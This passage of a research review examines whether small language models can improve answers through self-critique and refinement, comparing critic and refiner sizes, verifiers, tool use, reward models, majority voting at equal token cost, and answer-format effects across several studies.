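| Meeting planning | 16.0 / 24.0 | 9.0 / 8.0 | 32.0 / 34.0 |
| News summaries | 10.0 / 25.1 | 8.0 / 6.3 | 23.4 / 16.8 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 / 27.6 | 3.9 / 5.8 | 13.4 / 17.5 |
| Faster programs | 28.0 / 37.5 | 4.0 / 5.0 | 50.0 / 17.0 |
| Story sentences (GPT-4's scale) | 2.8 / 2.5 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 5.6 / 4.4 |

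The critic's size mattered least on every task in both families. For Qwen, the refiner's size mattered most, but for Gemma, the generator's size mattered more than the refiner's on three of the five tasks.

If the runs were independent, six scores near 50% on 500 tasks would typically differ by 5 or 6 points from best to worst by chance alone. The runs here share their tasks and two of their three models, so the spread due to chance should be smaller. Even so, chance could explain the 4-point range for Qwen critics on programs, though it is a less likely explanation for the 9-point range on meeting planning.

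Removing the critic usually lowered scores more than shrinking it did. Yang, Harris and colleagues compared a loop using the 0.6-billion-parameter critic with one in which the refiner revised the answer without criticism. They averaged the difference over all generator sizes and then over all refiner sizes. The tiny critic added about 10 points on meeting planning, 8 on logic puzzles, 5 on summaries and 9 to 11 on programs. On story sentences it added about 4 on GPT-4's scale. A critic can therefore be useful with far fewer than 10 billion parameters, at least when one of the other roles has a much larger model.

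The small critic's contribution is less clear. Its prompt included a worked example of good criticism, which a model could imitate without understanding the answer it was criticizing. A control that replaced the criticism with fixed advice, such as "check that each person is available", would show how much the specific criticism matters.

Another doubt comes from the published prompts, where the planning generator's worked example schedules two meetings outside the hours when people are available. The critic's example includes feedback on this mistake, and the refiner's example corrects it. If the models saw these examples as printed, the generators had a bad plan to imitate, which would have left more errors than usual for revision to fix. Huang and colleagues reran a writing task from the original self-refinement study and found that the benefit of revision depended on the first prompt.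 With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full requirements in the first prompt, revision lowered the score from 81.8% to 75.1%.

### How good the critiques were

To find out why the critic's size mattered so little, Yang, Harris and colleagues hand-scored samples of 50 critiques from the smallest and largest Qwen critics. A 5 meant the critique was complete and correct, a 4 that it was correct with omissions, a 3 that it was imperfect but not misleading, a 2 that it made at least one wrong recommendation, and a 1 that it was fundamentally wrong.

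In one example, a plan gave Ronald a 60-minute meeting when he needed 75 minutes, and scheduled Nancy before she was free. The 0.6-billion-parameter critic found only Ronald's problem and scored 4, while the 32-billion-parameter critic found both and scored 5. Yang, Harris and colleagues conclude that a larger critic mainly finds more errors and that the refiner does not always use the extra detail.

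On the logic puzzles, 36% of the small critic's critiques and 30% of the large critic's were misleading, so even the large critic was clearly far from reliable. With 50 critiques from each, the data are compatible with a difference ranging from 12 points in the small critic's favor to 24 points in the large one's. The flat results may mean that even a tiny model can criticize well enough, or that criticism is so difficult that a 32-billion-parameter model also does it badly.

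### When the refiner does harm

With a 32-billion-parameter generator and critic, 12 of the 30 combinations of task and refiner size scored below the unrevised answers, including some with refiners as large as 8 billion parameters. When the generator and critic had 14 billion parameters, 9 of 30 combinations scored lower, and when they had 8 billion, 8 did, all with refiners of 4 billion parameters or fewer. For Gemma, 8 of 20 combinations scored lower.

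The refiner size at which harm stopped depended on the generator, so these results don't show a fixed minimum size for refiners. An 8-billion-parameter refiner could make a 32-billion-parameter generator's answers worse, but it did no net harm to answers from a model of its own size. The break-even condition predicts this, since it is harder to meet when the first answers are better. In ordinary self-refinement the refiner is never smaller than the generator, so these failures are weak evidence about how well a small model revises its own answers.

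Yang, Harris and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the 0.6-billion-parameter refiner made a 32-billion-parameter model's answer worse. In 41, the refiner changed parts of the answer that were already right, even though the critique was not misleading. In the other nine, it followed bad advice that the 32-billion-parameter refiner ignored. Because they selected only cases where the small refiner failed, these counts don't show how often it fails.

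The study did not test a loop in which every model had fewer than 8 billion parameters. The closest test used Qwen3-8B in all three roles, and its final answers scored at least as well as its first answers on all five tasks. A 4-billion-parameter model might do worse at criticising and revising its own work, because the loop would have no larger model to disregard its mistakes.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

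An earlier paper by Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, argues instead that models fail at self-correction mainly because they cannot find their mistakes. The researchers collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2 Unicorn, a large Google model, to five kinds of puzzle. For four of these, at least three people marked the first wrong step in each solution, and their answers agreed almost perfectly. Five models then tried to identify the first wrong step or say that there was no mistake. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time.

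Tyen and colleagues tested correction separately by giving a program the location of the first mistake. The program kept the steps before it, had PaLM 2 generate the faulty step again until the result differed, and let the model continue from there. As a control, they did the same from a randomly chosen step. The table gives percentages.

| Task | PaLM 2 names the right step | Repair rate: true step / random step | Damage rate: true step / random step |
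|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 16.3 | 23.5 / 11.8 | 11.1 / 15.6 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 28.0 | 43.9 / 20.4 | 6.7 / 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 38.0 | 36.9 / 21.6 | 11.4 / 13.3 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 21.7 | 18.0 / 10.6 | 0.0 / 8.9 |
| Closing brackets | 14.4 | 18.1 / 5.2 | 6.8 / 15.9 |

Telling PaLM 2 the true location of the mistake raised the repair rate by a factor of 1.7 to 3.5, but more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every task. PaLM 2 was not told what was wrong with the step, so a good explanation might have helped further. The damage rates are rough because four of the tasks had only 45 right answers each. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, on the swapped-objects task, the method would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%.

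They also simulated error-finders of different accuracy. On most tasks, corrections began to fix more answers than they broke when the error-finder identified the right step about 60–70% of the time. This threshold applies only to error-finding, which was measured separately from the benefit, and none of the five models reached it on average. Increasing model size may not be the only way to reach it. After training on mistakes from the other tasks, PaLM 2 Otter, a much smaller model, beat the prompted Unicorn on four of the five tasks, although its best score was only 37.7%.

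*LLMs Cannot Spot Math Errors* (2025) reports that models fail to locate errors in students' solutions even when given a reference solution.

Huang and colleagues replaced a simpler judgement, whether the answer was right at all. In one condition an answer key stopped the loop as soon as the answer was right. In the other the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. These are the percentages correct after up to two rounds of revision:

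| Model and question set | First answer | With the answer key | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The answer key turned every loss into a gain, mainly by keeping the model from changing right answers. It also makes multiple-choice questions easier, because a model that knows it is wrong can guess again without criticizing its answer. The common-sense questions have five options, so a model that picks a new option each time it is wrong would correct half of its errors in two tries. GPT-3.5 corrected 57%. On school mathematics, where guessing hardly helps, it corrected 35%.

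Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the request for feedback on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-70B, and all of them lowered accuracy. Llama-2-70B lost the most, falling from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5% on school mathematics after two rounds. Both models have far more than 10 billion parameters, so difficulty judging their own answers was not limited to small models in 2023.

### Why the studies disagree

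Task type explains part of the disagreement between Tyen and colleagues, who attribute failures to the critique step, and Yang, Harris and colleagues, who find that the critic's size hardly matters. Most summaries can be improved, so a critic that names one missing fact is useful even if it overlooks others, but a logical argument with one wrong step needs a critic that finds that step. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of repeated code repair by GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also describes recovery from errors as depending overwhelmingly on the task.

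But meeting plans and logic puzzles have right and wrong answers too, and the 0.6-billion-parameter critic helped with both. The loop's design probably matters as much. In the experiments of Yang, Harris and colleagues, every answer gets exactly one revision, so the critic never decides whether to revise. They also excluded the hardest plans and puzzles because even their largest model struggled with them, so there were probably still many errors to repair. And most of their runs with small critics used a 32-billion-parameter refiner, which could ignore bad advice.

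The findings are also compatible if critics of all sizes often mislead the model. A larger critic would then help little, but telling the model exactly where its mistake is could still help a lot. Similarly, in the ARTIS experiments, a larger evaluator did not reliably help an 8-billion-parameter agent, but a perfect simulator helped it considerably.

*One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* tested self-refinement on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with smaller and cheaper models as critics. Revision did not reliably raise the share of problems solved and often lowered it. Critics reported flaws in working programs, and the generator added real bugs while trying to fix them. Smaller critics made this worse. Their false alarms also led to extra rounds, which raised the total cost. A loop that always makes exactly one revision cannot incur this added cost.

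Training can make a critic more useful even when the generator stays the same. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic for how much its feedback helped a fixed code generator. The trained critic raised the share of programs that passed their tests. So the quality of criticism can matter a great deal for code, even where the critic's size does not.

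### A better judge for a small model

*Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2024) separates the decision to revise from the revision. A verifier judges the first answer, and a refiner criticises and rewrites only the answers that the verifier rejects. The experiments used Gemma-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, which is slightly above the usual size limit for a small model. The trained refiner in the table was trained on critiques that the same model wrote when given a correct solution. Gemma-7B's first answers were correct on 36.3% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

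| Verifier | Refiner | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, prompted | Untrained | 36.3% |
| Answer key | Untrained | 37.7% |
| Gemma-7B, trained | Trained | 36.7% |
| GPT-4 | Trained | 42.5% |
| Answer key | Trained | 47.4% |

The paper's title attributes the problem to the verifier, and the results for the trained refiner support this. Without training, however, Gemma-7B gained only 1.4 points and repaired 2.1% of its errors, even when the answer key was used to identify exactly which answers to revise. On common-sense questions it repaired 22.4%, slightly fewer than if it had picked one of the other four options at random. Knowing which answers were wrong was not enough, because the untrained model could not explain or fix the errors.

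Without training, LLaMA-2-13B repaired 46.2% of its errors on the common-sense questions but only 4.0% on school mathematics. An untrained model's ability to refine its answers can therefore depend heavily on the task.

Replacing a small model's verifier with a stronger model can lower accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of LLaMA-2-13B that started at 42.7%. It scored 42.8% with its own trained verifier but only 31.5% with GPT-3.5 as the verifier, so revision must have spoiled at least a quarter of the right answers. Yet GPT-3.5 had the higher F1 score, a standard measure that combines how many errors a verifier catches with how often it is right when it flags one. The small verifier rarely triggered a harmful revision because Zhang and colleagues had set its cut-off to maximise final accuracy on practice questions. In Kim's experiment, too, a strong outside checker accepted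 many wrong answers from some models.

### Tools and reward models

Giving a small model a tool can also improve its judgement. Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, asked Llama-3.2-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, to check sums of three to ten three-digit numbers. Its accuracy fell steadily as the sums got longer. When the model could write and run a short program, most of the decline disappeared.

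The paper explains the result with a proof that a model checking sums without a tool must store an amount of information that grows with the cube of the range of numbers, while a model with a tool needs to store none. The proof treats addition as a long list of separate facts. A model that has learned the usual procedure for adding does not need this list, so the proof applies only to models that have not learned it.

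In the full method, the small model writes 64 solutions to each problem. It then writes code to check the calculations and discards the solutions that fail. A reward model scores the remaining solutions for correctness, and a weighted vote decides the answer. The same 1-billion-parameter model, further trained on larger models' judgements, both writes the code and serves as the reward model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, this system outperformed a single attempt by Llama-3.1-8B.

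On MATH problems, a 1-billion-parameter reward model with a code check also beat an 8-billion-parameter one without it. The check added 5.2 points with the smaller reward model and 4.0 points with the larger one. It helped most on problems of medium difficulty that depend on calculation. Scores fell on geometry and on the hardest problems, presumably because the errors there are in the reasoning rather than the arithmetic.

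For factual questions, Kang and colleagues replaced the code interpreter with documents. On history questions, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 28.0% with majority voting, 32.7% when it checked its answers against Wikipedia pages, and 38.7% when it checked them against documents written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o may have included some of the answers in its documents, but the Wikipedia result suggests that a small model can check facts better when it does not have to remember them.

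Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, left all the judging to a separate process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The reward models they used had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Depending on the method, the reward model either chooses among finished solutions or picks the most promising partial solutions after each step. The table shows results on MATH-500. The last column gives the share of single-attempt errors that the best combination removed.

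| Model | Single attempt | Majority voting | With reward model | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0% | 39.0% | 66.2% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8% | 66.4% | 80.6% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.4% | 68.4% | 85.6% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% | 49% |

The smallest models gained the most points, and Qwen2.5-0.5B removed a larger share of its errors than the 72-billion-parameter model. When Song and colleagues had Qwen-2 0.5B check its own answers to easier problems, it achieved only 1.6% of the possible improvement. The model generations and problems differ, but the contrast is very large. A model with half a billion parameters can produce correct answers often enough for a good judge to find them, even if it cannot recognise them itself.

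The result in the paper's title comes from a longer run, in which Llama-3.2-1B made 512 attempts per problem. It scored 72.2% on MATH-500, against 71.4% for a single attempt by Llama-3.1-405B. The four-problem difference is too small to show that the 1-billion-parameter system is better, but a tie would still be remarkable. On AIME 2024, a harder competition with 30 problems, the small model solved three and the large one seven.

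The small models also had a lot of help from larger ones. Qwen2.5-7B needed a 72-billion-parameter reward model to reach the 91.0% in the table, and reached 88.0% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Llama-3.2-1B often failed to mark its final answer in the expected format, so Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B to extract its answers. Some reward models did not suit the model they were judging. With two families of reward models, Llama-3.1-8B did worse with step-by-step search than with majority voting.

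### Hints based on the right answer

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested whether small models can explain their mistakes when given the correct answer. Eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters answered questions on arithmetic, logic and sports. For each wrong answer, the model received its own reasoning and the correct answer, then wrote a hint of one to three sentences without revealing the answer. It then tried the question again with the hint.

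Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points. Telling a model only that it was wrong and asking again raised it by 2.45 points. Many hints were vague or illogical, and longer hints were associated with smaller gains. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that cannot correct itself even with the right answer available is unlikely to do so without it.

The advantage over asking again is hard to interpret. The average for asking again covers only 31 of the 40 combinations of model and question set. Models that were asked again had to return only a final answer, while those given a hint could reason step by step, so some of the extra 2 points may come from reasoning a second time. The 4.4-point figure is also an average across answer-length limits as low as 256 tokens, which could cut off long reasoning. The models retried only their wrong answers, so the test could not detect any damage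 to right ones.

Zhang and colleagues' training data provide a less restrictive version of this test. Their models critiqued wrong solutions with access to a complete correct solution, not just the final answer. A program discarded badly formatted critiques and those that did not arrive at the right answer. The model then used each remaining critique to revise the wrong solution. On school mathematics, 27% of Gemma-7B's critiques and 40% of LLaMA-2-13B's led to a right answer. On common-sense questions, the figures were 36% and 67%.

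Gemma-7B repaired only 2.1% of its school mathematics errors when it had to write critiques without a correct solution to consult. Its repair rate with informed critiques is higher partly because the critique data include only questions that the model had solved at least once in ten attempts. Still, informed critiques seem to help a 7-billion-parameter model considerably, although it fails to use most of them.

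## Controls for token cost and answer format

When a model does better after a hint or a critique, part of the gain may come from having another chance to reason. The same may be true of any method that calls a model several times, because repeated attempts can raise accuracy even without critique. If self-refinement uses seven calls and its baseline uses one, a higher score does not show that critique was the best use of the six extra calls.

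Grading can also distort scores. A grading program usually looks for the answer in a set form, such as a number in a box on the last line, and marks a response wrong if it finds none. Suppose the booking model works out that flight C is best but reaches its token limit before naming it, so the program records an error. If a second call produces "flight C", the score rises, though the model corrected no mistake. A long revision can also run out of tokens and replace a right answer with one the program can't read. If small models lose more answers in these ways than large ones, the results will look like a threshold in self-critique.

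### The same tokens spent on voting

In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) compared seven procedures with majority voting at equal numbers of generated tokens. The tests used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. Each model wrote 16 independent solutions to every question. Mirzaei drew smaller groups from these solutions and counted their votes to calculate the accuracy of voting at any token count up to that of all 16. Mirzaei then counted every token each procedure generated, including critiques, and compared the procedure's accuracy with that of voting at the same average token count.

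The 1.5-billion-parameter model got 72.0% of the GSM8K questions right in a single attempt of about 292 tokens. Self-refinement with three rounds of criticism used 1,784 tokens and left overall accuracy unchanged at 72.0%. Voting on the answers from six attempts used about as many tokens as self-refinement and scored 78.3%.

The table gives the difference in points between each procedure and voting using the same number of tokens, first for GSM8K and then for MATH-500. Forced Reflexion is Mirzaei's variant in which the model always retries. In debate, three copies of the model read one another's solutions, revise their own and then vote.

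| Procedure | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-refinement | −6.3 / −6.3 | −4.7 / −5.1 | −3.6 / −6.3 |
| Forced Reflexion | −5.0 / −9.0 | −5.3 / −4.2 | −5.5 / −10.1 |
| Self-selection from eight | −7.7 / −8.1 | −4.9 / −14.1 | −2.6 / −2.4 |
| Debate | −5.2 / −5.6 | −2.3 / −2.4 | – |
| Reflexion | +3.9 / +1.7 | −1.4 / −1.5 | – |
| Planning before solving | −0.1 / −0.2 | −1.7 / +4.9 | – |
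| Single attempt | +1.9 / +3.2 | −1.1 / +5.7 | −1.5 / −1.2 |

No procedure was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons. Self-refinement, forced Reflexion and self-selection account for all ten comparisons in which a procedure was reliably worse, after a correction for testing several procedures on the same questions. Only two of those ten remain after a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons: self-selection by the 3-billion-parameter model and forced Reflexion by the 7-billion-parameter model, both on MATH-500. With 150 questions, the margin of error is usually 5 or 6 points, so the experiment could easily miss a small benefit. But self-refinement, forced Reflexion and self-selection scored below voting in all 18 of their comparisons, which would be unlikely if they were as good as voting.

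Self-refinement did not improve on a single attempt either. The two scores were identical in five of the six combinations of model and question set, and self-refinement got four fewer questions right in the sixth. So many exact ties suggest that revision rarely changed an answer, but a scoring error could also produce them. Mirzaei found and corrected such an error in the self-selection results.

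Mirzaei counted only the tokens the models wrote, which favours methods that reread a lot of text. Self-selection has to read all eight solutions. When Mirzaei included the tokens read, self-selection's deficit for the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points.

*Think More or Read More?* (2026) also finds that self-refinement brings only small gains for the extra tokens it uses. Llama-3.2-3B gained almost nothing from up to three rounds, and the strongest models had few errors left to fix. The gains came mainly from models in between. If this pattern is general, the benefit rises with ability up to middling models and then falls, so a study that compares only weak and middling models, or only middling and strong ones, would show just one of these trends.

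Voting is not always the best use of tokens either. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five votes with Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B on the same two question sets. They calculated that a perfect gate, which decides for each question whether to vote or keep a single attempt, would achieve 1.09 to 1.74 times the accuracy of always voting with less than a third of the computation. No real gate is perfect, but the result implies that voting overturns some right answers from these very small models.

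### Judging against counting

Self-selection allows a cleaner test because the model and a vote-counting program can choose from the same solutions, so only the final choice differs. Mirzaei had each model write eight solutions and pick one, then scored the most common answer among those eight. The single-attempt column is an average from the separate pool of 16.

| Model and question set | Single attempt | Model chooses | Program counts | Choosing minus counting |
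|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 70.1 | 71.3 | 79.3 | −8.0 |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 44.1 | 46.7 | 58.0 | −11.3 |
| 3 billion, GSM8K | 84.4 | 84.0 | 89.3 | −5.3 |
| 3 billion, MATH-500 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 69.3 | −17.3 |
| 7 billion, GSM8K | 90.1 | 90.7 | 92.7 | −2.0 |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 67.9 | 71.3 | 72.7 | −1.3 |

The smallest model's choices were barely better than a single attempt, as expected, since it picked the first solution in the list about three-quarters of the time. Writing seven more solutions did not improve the 3-billion-parameter model's results over a single attempt on either set. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap between choosing and counting is small enough that it could be due to chance.

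This suggests a threshold for selection. In this model family, choosing an answer is less accurate than counting votes at 3 billion parameters and about as accurate at 7 billion. But a model could match the vote count without any skill at judging, by always picking the most common answer, and the larger models do pick it more often. The 1.5-billion-parameter model chose a different answer on 85 of the 300 questions, the 3-billion-parameter model on 65 and the 7-billion-parameter model on 32.

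When the largest model departed from the majority answer, it was usually a mistake. In 11 of those 32 cases exactly one of the two answers was right, and the model chose the right one in three. The two smaller models together chose the right one in 8 of 79 such cases. Eleven cases are too few to tell whether the largest model judges any better. The apparent threshold is therefore the size at which a model stops doing worse than a majority vote, and Mirzaei's results do not show a size at which an untrained model's judgement does better.

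Rewriting shows no such threshold. Self-refinement trailed voting on MATH-500 by 6.3 points at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and forced Reflexion trailed by slightly more at 7 billion than at 1.5 billion. Rewriting might become worthwhile above 7 billion parameters, but the trend up to that size doesn't suggest that it would.

The selection prompt limits these conclusions. It required the model to reply with only the number of the best solution, so the model could not compare the solutions in writing before choosing. A prompt that allowed reasoning might lower the threshold.

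Each call was also limited to 1,024 tokens, which cut off some MATH-500 solutions before they reached an answer. This affects voting less because only some of the attempts have to finish, while methods that write one solution lost 10% or more of their answers. On the 109 questions for which every method gave the 7-billion-parameter model a readable answer, self-selection scored a statistically significant 2.7 points higher than voting with the same number of tokens. These are mostly the shorter and easier questions, so the result does not replace the main one, but it leaves open whether a model of this size can choose answers better than voting does.

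Every answer on GSM8K was readable, so unreadable answers cannot explain why self-refinement and forced Reflexion trailed voting by 3.6 to 6.3 points.

### Reflexion without reflection

The 1.5-billion-parameter model never reflected or retried under ordinary Reflexion, even though the method appears to be one of the better ones for it. After each attempt, the model had to state whether its final answer was correct. It answered yes on all 300 questions, although the grader marked 26% of its GSM8K answers and 54% of its MATH-500 answers wrong. The loop therefore always stopped after one attempt, which kept token use low. When Mirzaei forced the same model to reflect and retry, its score fell from 74.0% to 71.3% on GSM8K and from 46.0% to 43.3% on MATH-500.

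The 3-billion-parameter model retried 23% of the GSM8K questions and 69% of the MATH-500 questions. Only about 39% of its first answers on MATH-500 were wrong, so it must have retried many questions it had already answered correctly. Its MATH-500 score hardly changed, from 61.3% with a single attempt to 62.0% with retries. Neither model was good at detecting its errors, since the smaller one never judged its answers wrong and the larger one did so too often. A differently worded self-check prompt might have produced different retry rates.

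*Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) reports that a second call to the model repaired four programs on HumanEval but broke 51, cutting the score from 95.1% to 66.5%. Adding a confidence gate kept the score at 95.1% by skipping revision on 163 of 164 problems. These results show why Mirzaei wants researchers to report how often an optional step runs. Without that figure, a reader could credit revision for the gated score, even though the model skipped it on almost every problem.

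### Refining before voting

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their method, the model writes eight solutions and takes each through four rounds of revision. In each round it continues or rewrites the solution, criticises it and corrects it. A program then counts votes on the eight revised answers. These are the percentages correct on MATH-500:

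| Model | Single attempt | Vote of eight | Refine, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.2 | 29.4 | 58.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 46.4 | 49.8 | 56.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 56.8 | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 81.6 |

The weakest model gained by far the most, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models needed a minimum level of ability to benefit. However, as Bilal and colleagues acknowledge, both methods started with eight solutions but did not use equal computation. Voting takes 8 calls to the model, while their refinement method takes 104. Their computing estimates imply that refinement used roughly 34 times as much computation as voting for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, if eight attempts use eight times as much as one.

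Extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the rise to 58.0%. Taking a vote among eight answers raised this model's score by only 3.2 points, and Bilal and colleagues found that larger samples mostly repeat the same lines of reasoning.

The low starting score may matter more. Mirzaei's Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 44.1% on MATH-500 questions in a single attempt, and voting over eight answers raised this to 58.0%, the score Bilal and colleagues reached with 104 calls. Liu and colleagues' version started at 54.4%. Bilal and colleagues call their 7-billion-parameter model an "Instruct" version but not their 1.5-billion-parameter one, so the smaller model may not have had instruction tuning. Its first attempts may often have been unfinished or hard for the program to read, in which case later rounds would have given it more chances to state an answer properly. Bilal and colleagues do not report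 how many answers were unreadable.

Bilal and colleagues also tested the method without the critique. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then scored 55.6% on MATH-500, so rewriting without criticism accounts for most of the gain. The critique added 2.4 points, or 12 of 500 questions, which could be chance. Averaged over five question sets, it added 3.8 points for this model and 1.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Bilal and colleagues conclude that explicit critique is especially useful for weaker models. However, the averages give equal weight to two competitions with 30 problems each, where one more correct answer raises that competition's score by 3.3 points.

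In their example of a successful critique, the original answer was already right. The critic objected to the reasoning and proposed an equation that would make the angle in question negative. The model ignored the equation and wrote a new derivation, which looks more like a fresh attempt than the repair of a known error.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Mirzaei revised one solution repeatedly, while Bilal and colleagues revised eight and used a vote to cancel isolated mistakes. They found that revising individual solutions did more harm than good for some models and rounds. A fair test of combining revision with voting would compare it with a vote on as many fresh solutions as the same number of tokens could produce.

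*CoRefine* (2026) comes closer to comparing methods at equal token use. It uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop revising. With DeepSeek-8B, it scored 11.7 points higher than a vote over 20 answers on HMMT25, a difficult mathematics competition, using almost the same number of tokens. Refinement can therefore beat voting at 8 billion parameters, at least on hard problems and with a good rule for when to stop.

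### Changed answers and newly readable answers

Chen, Qu and Wang measured how much of the change in a score after revision comes from the format of the answers. They divide the change into three parts:

change in accuracy = C + R − L.

C, the content change, counts only questions on which the program could read both answers. It equals the share that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. R is the share of questions where the first answer was unreadable and the revised one was right. L is the share where the first answer was right and the revised one was unreadable. A question with two unreadable answers counts as wrong both times, so it doesn't affect C, R, or L.

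For Qwen3.5-2B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, revision raised the score by 8.0 points. R was 10.7 points, L was 0.3 and C was −2.3. Among the answers that the program could read both times, revision introduced more errors than it corrected, even though the overall score rose.

The study covers four Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and Gemma-4-12B. Most tests used 200 to 400 questions, and each model reviewed its answer up to twice. The table gives the total change in points, followed by the content change.

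| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | +1.0 / +1.0 | +2.0 / −2.3 | −4.0 / −4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | −1.7 / −2.3 | +8.0 / −2.3 | −2.3 / −5.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | +1.0 / −0.3 | +10.5 / 0.0 | +3.0 / +0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.8 / +0.3 | +14.5 / +0.7 | +1.5 / −0.7 |
| Gemma-4-12B | +0.5 / 0.0 | +4.0 / 0.0 | – |

The content change was negative in five of the six tests of the two smallest models and close to zero for the others. The small models changed between 4.5% and 19.9% of their readable answers on these sets, while the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models changed at most 3.1%. If there is a threshold between 2 and 4 billion parameters, crossing it only helps a model avoid harm. The larger models hardly changed any answers, so they did not repair their mistakes.

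There were a few real gains elsewhere. The content change was +3.0 points for Qwen3.5-4B on short factual questions from TriviaQA and +2.4 points for Qwen3.5-9B on HumanEval.

In a statistical model that treats the questions as the main source of uncertainty, the odds of a harmful change are 21 times higher for the two small models than for the 4- and 9-billion-parameter ones. But the comparison includes only four models. Four models can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so a test that treats each model as one observation cannot give a p-value below one in three. Chen, Qu and Wang therefore claim a difference between these particular models, not a general effect of model size.

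Prompt wording also mattered. With an earlier set of prompts, many revisions ran out of tokens, and revision lowered Qwen3.5-4B's GSM8K score by 6.8 points, 6.5 of them due to answer format. After Chen, Qu and Wang asked for shorter revisions and raised the token limits, revision raised the score by 1.0 point. In Kim's experiment, a self-check lowered the same model's GSM8K score by 15.5 points, and unreadable revisions may explain part of that loss.

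Chen, Qu and Wang describe the content change as stable across the two sets of prompts, but for the smallest model it went from +4.4 to −4.7 points on ARC. The harm that revision does to very small models may therefore also depend on the prompt.

### Forcing a readable answer

The three-way split cannot prove that a gain was only a matter of format, because an answer that becomes readable may also have changed. To test this, Chen, Qu and Wang kept the models' existing reasoning and added a short line asking for the final answer. They then used constrained decoding, which limits a model to a permitted list of tokens. The list contained only the option letters for multiple-choice questions and mostly digits for GSM8K. This made every first answer and every revision readable.

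This removed 55% to 85% (median 71%) of the gap between the total change and the content change in the six tests where more than 8% of first answers had been unreadable. Qwen3.5-9B's gain on MMLU fell from 14.5 to 5.3 points, and Qwen3.5-4B's from 10.5 to 4.8. Most of the original gain therefore came from producing a readable answer.

The remaining 5 points are harder to explain. Revision may have repaired some answers that the first pass left unfinished, which the content measure excludes because it covers only pairs of readable answers. Or the request for a letter may have prompted a new answer. In an earlier probe, Chen, Qu and Wang continued the unfinished answers with "Therefore, my final answer is". On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-4B then answered correctly 63.5% of the time, while full revision had recovered about 19%. But on MMLU and a set of common-sense questions, full revision recovered more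 than the probe.

The controls for token cost and answer format overlap when the first attempt stops at its token limit. A second call then gives the model more room to reason and another chance to present its answer. Raising the limit on the first call might produce the same gain without any critique.

Chen, Qu and Wang also tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Revision raised their scores by 8.0 to 27.5 points across five tests, and the content change was zero in every test. These results provide little evidence on whether larger models can correct their reasoning or benefit from revision only through format. Between 22% and 49% of the models' first answers were unreadable, and four of the five tests exceeded the study's own limit of 25%. The content measure covered only 51% to 74% of the questions, probably the easier ones with short solutions.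 One test also stopped at 153 of its 200 questions because the free service withdrew the model. The results mainly show that the token limits were too tight for models that write at length.

### Whether any threshold is sharp

An older debate about language models is relevant when a method appears to start working at a certain model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not predict it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues in response that many of these jumps in ability come from how the models' answers are scored.

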